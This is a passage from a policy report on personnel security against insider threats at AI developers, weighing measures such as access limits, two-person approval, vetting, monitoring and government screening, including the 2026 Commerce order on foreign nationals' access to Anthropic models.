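Some outside checks exist. OpenAI says it has ISO 27001 certification and undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and its controls include screening staff and handling their departure. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, accountants examine whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. They might sample access requests and check that each had the required approval.

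These audits are better evidence than a promise, because someone outside the company has looked at its records. They can show that a second person clicked "approve", but usually not whether that person read the request. The company also helps decide which systems and controls the auditors examine, and the full results are normally confidential. The same audits are passed by thousands of ordinary businesses that have nothing a foreign intelligence service would want.

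Anthropic promises that an outside party will check about once a year whether the company has followed its policy's main procedures. Anthropic says this review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the company published its risk reports on time without judging whether an employee could steal a model. Outside experts must examine the risk reports only in some circumstances, such as when a report covers an extremely capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

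| Type of evidence | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Anthropic's plan to log and analyse insiders' behaviour | What the company intends |
| The company's own test | OpenAI's use of its models to attack its barriers | Weaknesses that the company chose to look for and report |
| Outside audit of procedures | SOC 2 Type II | Whether staff followed the stated controls |
| Outside test of the defences | A trusted person with an employee's access tries to remove a dummy file | Whether the controls would stop a real insider |

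Results from integrity tests of staff would be the most informative evidence about insiders. RAND recommends such tests from SL4 upwards, and companies may already run tests like these privately, but no leading developer appears to have published any results.

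## Which personnel measures would work at an AI company

Without such results, we have to judge personnel measures mainly by how they have worked elsewhere. Pathogen laboratories, intelligence agencies and hospitals have used most of them for years, but an AI company differs from all three in ways that make some measures more effective and others less so.

### How an AI company differs

Someone who copies model weights leaves the original file in place, so checking the company's files would not reveal the theft. A pathogen thief has to carry something out of the building, even if it is only a few cells. However, nearly every copy of the weights has to pass through computers that the company controls, and unlike a laboratory freezer, those computers can slow, record or block the transfer.

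AI researchers also use models all day. If a control added ten minutes to every experiment, a team of 100 people who each ran six experiments a day would lose 100 hours a day, and some of them would look for a way around it. But most researchers don't need a copy of the weights that they can read and move, because they only need to send requests to a model or run experiments through a restricted system.

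The workforce is unusually international. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Researchers can also join a competitor within days, so a company whose controls are too unpleasant may lose them and their knowledge.

A private company also lacks a state's powers. An intelligence agency can search police and intelligence records, and applicants who lie on its forms may be committing a crime. A company relies mostly on what applicants disclose and what it can buy from commercial databases, and its heaviest penalties are dismissal and a lawsuit.

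### Fewer people with access

Giving fewer people access works against careless, contrarian and malicious insiders, because people cannot leak or misuse what they cannot reach. The evidence is mostly arithmetic and case histories. Teixeira, for example, could read secret intelligence only because his job was to maintain the network that carried it.

An AI company can go further than an intelligence agency by letting people use a model without being able to copy it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo recommends securing every route to the weights, including those insiders use, with limits on data flow and isolated networks for work that needs the most freedom.

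The easiest permissions to remove are those nobody uses, because removing them doesn't interrupt anyone's current work. Suppose 400 people can open the weights but only 120 have done so in the past three months. If each has a 0.1% chance of causing a breach in a given year, removing access for the other 280 lowers the yearly risk of a breach from 33% to 11%. The actual reduction would be smaller for accidents, since people who never open the weights rarely mishandle them.

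Ideas are harder to restrict, but companies have begun to separate the people who discuss them. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has closed off parts of its offices, and that even senior vice-presidents at Meta need approval to enter its Superintelligence Lab's building. These restrictions slow collaboration. Very short access lists also mean that a problem can go unfixed while the one person able to fix it is away.

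### Two-person approval

Two-person approval is most useful against contrarian and malicious insiders who act alone. It also catches some honest mistakes, though in the hospital trial a second nurse improved detection only modestly. Pathogen laboratories offer little evidence on how well it works, because US rules do not require them to use it.

An AI company should reserve the approval rule for rare actions that are hard to reverse, such as exporting weights or switching off monitoring. An approver can read two requests a week properly, but will start approving them without reading if 60 arrive each day.

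The rule should also require two people to agree before anyone opens a test network to the internet, but let any one person close it, so that the rule does not delay an urgent fix.

Approvers should be experienced and work outside the requester's team. The company can plant bad requests to measure how many get through, much as it sends fake phishing emails. It would need to plant many, because approvers who caught 18 out of 20 could still be missing as many as 28% in the long run.

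### Background checks and continuous vetting

Background checks mainly help against malicious insiders who already have something to hide. They did little in the pathogen and espionage cases, because most of the insiders either had clean records when they were hired or changed afterwards.

Confirming identity may be the most valuable personnel measure at an AI company. Constantin reports that Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes North Korean operatives who got remote IT jobs at American companies with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Meeting new employees in person and inspecting their original documents is cheap and should stop many such applicants.

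A recent arrest shows what even a careful check can miss. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. It dismissed an engineer accused of placing the device and reported him to the FBI, which arrested him in October. OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices, but no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights (Tucker 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). The complaint gives no purpose for the recordings, and the accusations are still unproven.

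The engineer, a Saudi national, had attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that he had seemed an ideal candidate. If the charge is true, searching meeting rooms was more useful than checking his employment history, and limits on copying weights would not have helped because he was targeting conversations.

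Continuous vetting could catch someone whose circumstances change after joining, but debts and arrests are weak signs of disloyalty. An AI company could follow up on alerts more easily than the Defense Department because it has fewer people to monitor. If 2% of people trigger an alert each year, a group of 100 with access to the weights would produce about two alerts, few enough for someone to talk to each person and offer help. But a company can't automatically search the government's criminal and travel records. Gekker and colleagues recommend repeating checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly. Such checks intrude considerably on privacy, so they make sense only for the most sensitive jobs.

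### Polygraphs

Polygraphs are meant to expose malicious insiders, but they flag far too many innocent people when spies are rare. They do not help against a careless engineer or a contrarian who has not yet decided to break a rule. AI companies should not ask for an exception to the US law that restricts polygraph use.

### Monitoring behaviour

Monitoring what employees do can detect careless, contrarian and malicious acts. The State Department's alarm on well-known people's passport files worked because it responded to a curious worker's actions. Predicting who will become an insider threat is much harder. Martin and Mercer report that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with only a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour, and that specialists are still struggling to find reliable predictors.

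A company should set alarms for specific events, such as a large transfer or an employee searching for a model unrelated to their work. Just Security also recommends recording what employees ask internal models and what the models produce, since a model can generate dangerous information that nobody stored in a file.

Those records would be very intrusive, because employees may use the same model to draft a complaint about their manager or ask about an illness. The company could limit the intrusion by having software scan for a few serious acts and requiring two people to approve before anyone reads an individual's records. The people who run the monitoring are also insiders, and they can see more of their colleagues' activity than most employees can, so they need supervision too.

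### Reporting mistakes without blame

No-blame reporting addresses careless insiders, whom vetting mostly misses. It has a good record in pathogen laboratories of getting exposed workers treated and uncovering faulty methods.

Staff at an AI company should be able to report near misses, and to report an open connection or a misplaced copy of the weights within minutes, without fear of punishment for an honest error. This protection should cover an engineer who took a shortcut and admitted it, but it cannot cover someone who knowingly copied the weights.

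Reports are more valuable if companies share them. Anthropic, for example, found its own incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked information and incident sharing as the second most important of the security projects they considered.

The main drawback of frank reports is that they could become evidence in a lawsuit like California's, so a company's lawyers may prefer that nobody write them. Gekker and colleagues suggest legal protection for reports made in good faith. That protection should cover the employee who reports a fault, but not a company that reads the report and does nothing.

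### Channels for dissent

A protected channel for raising concerns gives a potential contrarian an alternative to breaking a rule. It can help with people who object on grounds of conscience, but not with someone who just wants to try an unreleased model.

There is little evidence that reporting channels prevent leaks. Staff at pathogen laboratories rarely use their anonymous reporting line, which suggests that publishing a telephone number is not enough. At an AI company, the channel should lead to someone who can pause a test and must reply by a fixed date. Contractors should also be able to use it.

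If staff raised 50 concerns a year and each took ten hours to examine, the work would fill only about a quarter of one person's time. Managers may object more to the risk that a complaint will delay a release than to the workload.

### Contractors and departures

Contractors can be any kind of insider. Snowden was a contractor, and so was the worker through whom the Discord group reportedly got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's misconfigured tests involved an outside partner whose responsibilities were unclear.

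An AI company should give each contractor a named account on its own systems that expires when the task ends. Before an evaluation starts, the company should do its own check of the network, no matter who built it. These controls slow outside testing and may be a burden for small evaluators. A company could also use them as a pretext for shutting out evaluators who criticise it, so it should apply the same conditions to every evaluator.

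Exit procedures are mainly for malicious insiders with a grudge, though they also catch people who forget they have company files at home. The company can end someone's access within minutes, check for recent large transfers and recover equipment, but it can't remove what the person remembers. How an employer dismisses someone also matters, as shown by the case of Edward Lee Howard, who spied after the CIA dismissed him. If a company treats everyone who resigns as a suspect, employees will hide their plans to leave until the last day.

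### The measures compared

| Measure | Insiders it mainly addresses | Evidence from other fields | Main cost at an AI company | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | All | Strong logic, few measurements | Slower research | Adopt first |
| Two-person approval | Contrarian, malicious | Modest benefit in hospitals | Staff time | Use for rare, irreversible actions |
| Background checks | Malicious | Few refusals; most spies turned later | Privacy, hiring delays | Check everyone's identity; go deeper for a few |
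| Continuous vetting | Malicious | Weak warning signs | Privacy | Only for the most sensitive jobs |
| Polygraphs | Malicious | Poor for screening | False accusations, lost staff | Reject |
| Monitoring | All | Good for specific acts, poor for predicting people | Privacy, stress | Adopt, with limits on who reads the records |
| No-blame reporting | Careless | Good in pathogen laboratories | Legal exposure | Adopt first |
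| Channels for dissent | Contrarian | Thin; staff rarely use some channels | Delayed releases | Adopt, because it is cheap and also brings warnings |
| Contractor controls | All | Several failures without them | Slower outside testing | Adopt first |
| Exit procedures | Malicious, some careless | Case histories | Small if done politely | Adopt |

### The case for government-backed vetting

A government could make background checks and continuous vetting much more thorough. Nevo wants CISA and the agency that investigates clearance applicants to design screening for AI staff with sensitive access. He says this may require exceptions to employment law and points to US nuclear regulation as a precedent.

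Nevo's argument is partly economic. An AI company suffers only some of the harm if a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, so it will spend too little on prevention. Spending heavily may also put it behind competitors that spend less. He therefore wants the government to develop the tools for SL5 now, even if companies do not adopt them all at once. He also proposes that government teams attack important AI systems every three months, sometimes with an insider's credentials. This would test whether the controls could stop a rogue employee, which vetting cannot do.

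Gekker and colleagues describe two versions of government vetting. One would extend national security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs. The other would use parts of the clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. They argue that commercial checks can't reveal whether someone is vulnerable to blackmail or in contact with foreign spies.

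The best argument for security clearances may be that they let the government share intelligence with the company. An intelligence agency that learns a foreign service is courting a particular researcher may be unable to warn a company where nobody has a clearance. But solving that problem requires clearing only a few people on the security team, not the research staff.

The experts behind the agenda ranked vetting tenth among its projects for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. Only 14 people took part in the workshop that scored the projects, so a place just inside or outside the top ten means little. Nevo is also a senior author of the agenda, so it isn't fully independent support for his own proposal. Three other authors work for Irregular, the company that built Anthropic's misconfigured tests. They disclosed that Irregular could profit from several recommendations,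 but they did not list vetting as one of them.

Other writers base their case on the nature of the technology. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) compared AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories, and *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that AI companies' security should not be a private business decision. But the comparison with pathogens supports a less demanding check than a security clearance, because US rules require a clearance only for unescorted work with smallpox. Other laboratory staff undergo an FBI records check, which is open to most foreign nationals and would be easier to copy.

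Full clearances would also be slow. Suppose a company needed 50 cleared researchers and a fifth of them left each year. If each of the ten replacements waited eight months for clearance, the company would lose nearly seven person-years of work on sensitive projects every year.

President Trump moved towards the voluntary version in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, but the memorandum does not specify whom the government would vet, by what standard, or how someone could challenge the result.

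The deadline passed in early October. In December, the NSA said it was working with AI companies because foreign intelligence services were targeting their "models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The statement Lotz quotes does not mention vetting, so it is unclear whether any company has received help with vetting.

### The June 2026 dispute over foreign nationals

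On June 12, about a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department took a much blunter approach. It ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models without a licence. The order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no way to separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

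Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood the concern to be a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that it considered minor. Neither explanation includes an accusation against an employee. The order restricted Anthropic's foreign staff because export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country.

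More than 100 security experts and company leaders asked the government to withdraw the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the terms. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

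The episode worried other companies because officials could do the same to any future model. Just Security cites a report that the administration had earlier considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models but dropped the idea after companies objected.

Such a ban would exclude a large share of the researchers who build and test the safeguards, and it would miss every American spy. It might also have missed the engineer charged in October, who had a green card, because export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens.

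### Vetting people without excluding nationalities

Just Security proposes that companies judge individuals instead. Defence contractors and chipmakers already use written plans for who may see controlled technology and how the company screens those people. An AI company could adapt these plans and add more checks for people who could do more damage.

| Access | Suggested vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government watchlists |
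| Unreleased models, or tests of dangerous capabilities | Review of significant contacts with countries of concern |
| Moving weights or disabling safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, review of finances and foreign influence, continuous vetting |

California law complicates the deeper checks. If an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character, it must tell the person what the investigation covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. A specialist in economic espionage told the Senate that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, since companies don't want to give a suspected spy the assessment.

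Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. That would protect intelligence sources, but a researcher could lose their job without learning why. An independent reviewer with access to the sensitive information should be able to overturn a mistake.

This approach may also do little to avoid excluding nationalities in practice. Existing rules for defence technology count regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their citizens as warning signs. If 200 researchers at a company grew up in China and 150 of them regularly visited their parents there, the rules could flag all 150. The approach is fairer than a ban only if reviewers treat family contact as a reason to ask questions and approve most of the people who answer them satisfactorily.

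Even then, Chinese nationals may need individual licences for controlled technology, and US policy is to deny them licences for military technical data. Just Security accepts that companies may have to keep them out of some weapons-related tests, while giving them access to models for other work.

### Whether heavy security backfires

The most serious objection to strict security is that it could make containment worse. Talented researchers might leave for a less careful competitor or another country, and those who stayed might stop reporting problems. Gekker and colleagues, who support stronger vetting, accept that excessive restrictions can slow research and put off the best candidates.

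Nobody seems to have measured how many AI researchers would refuse vetting, but the number of people a company would lose depends heavily on how many the rules cover. If deep vetting drove away one person in 20, a company that vetted all 2,000 employees would lose 100 people. If it vetted only the 100 who could move model weights or disable safeguards, it would lose five.

Supporters of vetting can also reply that, without a trusted way to judge individuals, a government may respond to a spying scandal by restricting a whole nationality, which would drive away far more people than vetting would. The June order makes this fear credible, although better vetting might not have prevented that order, since it began with a dispute about a model's safeguards.

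It is harder to prevent vetting from discouraging employees from speaking up. A clearance investigation can cover a person's mental health treatment and social media posts, so an employee who is depressed or publicly critical of the company has reason to keep quiet. A researcher who fails a government check might also lose access to sensitive work everywhere, whereas one fired by a company can work for a competitor. The power to withdraw approval from a company's staff would also give officials another way to apply pressure in a dispute, such as the one over military uses of Anthropic's models, after which the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

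Limiting deep vetting to a small group helps less here, because safety researchers often need sensitive access to do their jobs. But many of them only need to use and test an unreleased model, which a company can allow without letting them copy it. They would then fall into the middle group in Just Security's scheme and avoid questions about their finances or health.

Vetting also needs to be separate from complaints, so that officials cannot count a lawful disclosure against someone. If someone loses approval after making such a disclosure, a reviewer outside the company should examine the decision. With these protections in place, deeper vetting is reasonable for the few dozen people who could move the model weights. Otherwise, a company would do better to use identity checks, tight limits on copying and a simple records check like the FBI's for pathogen laboratories.
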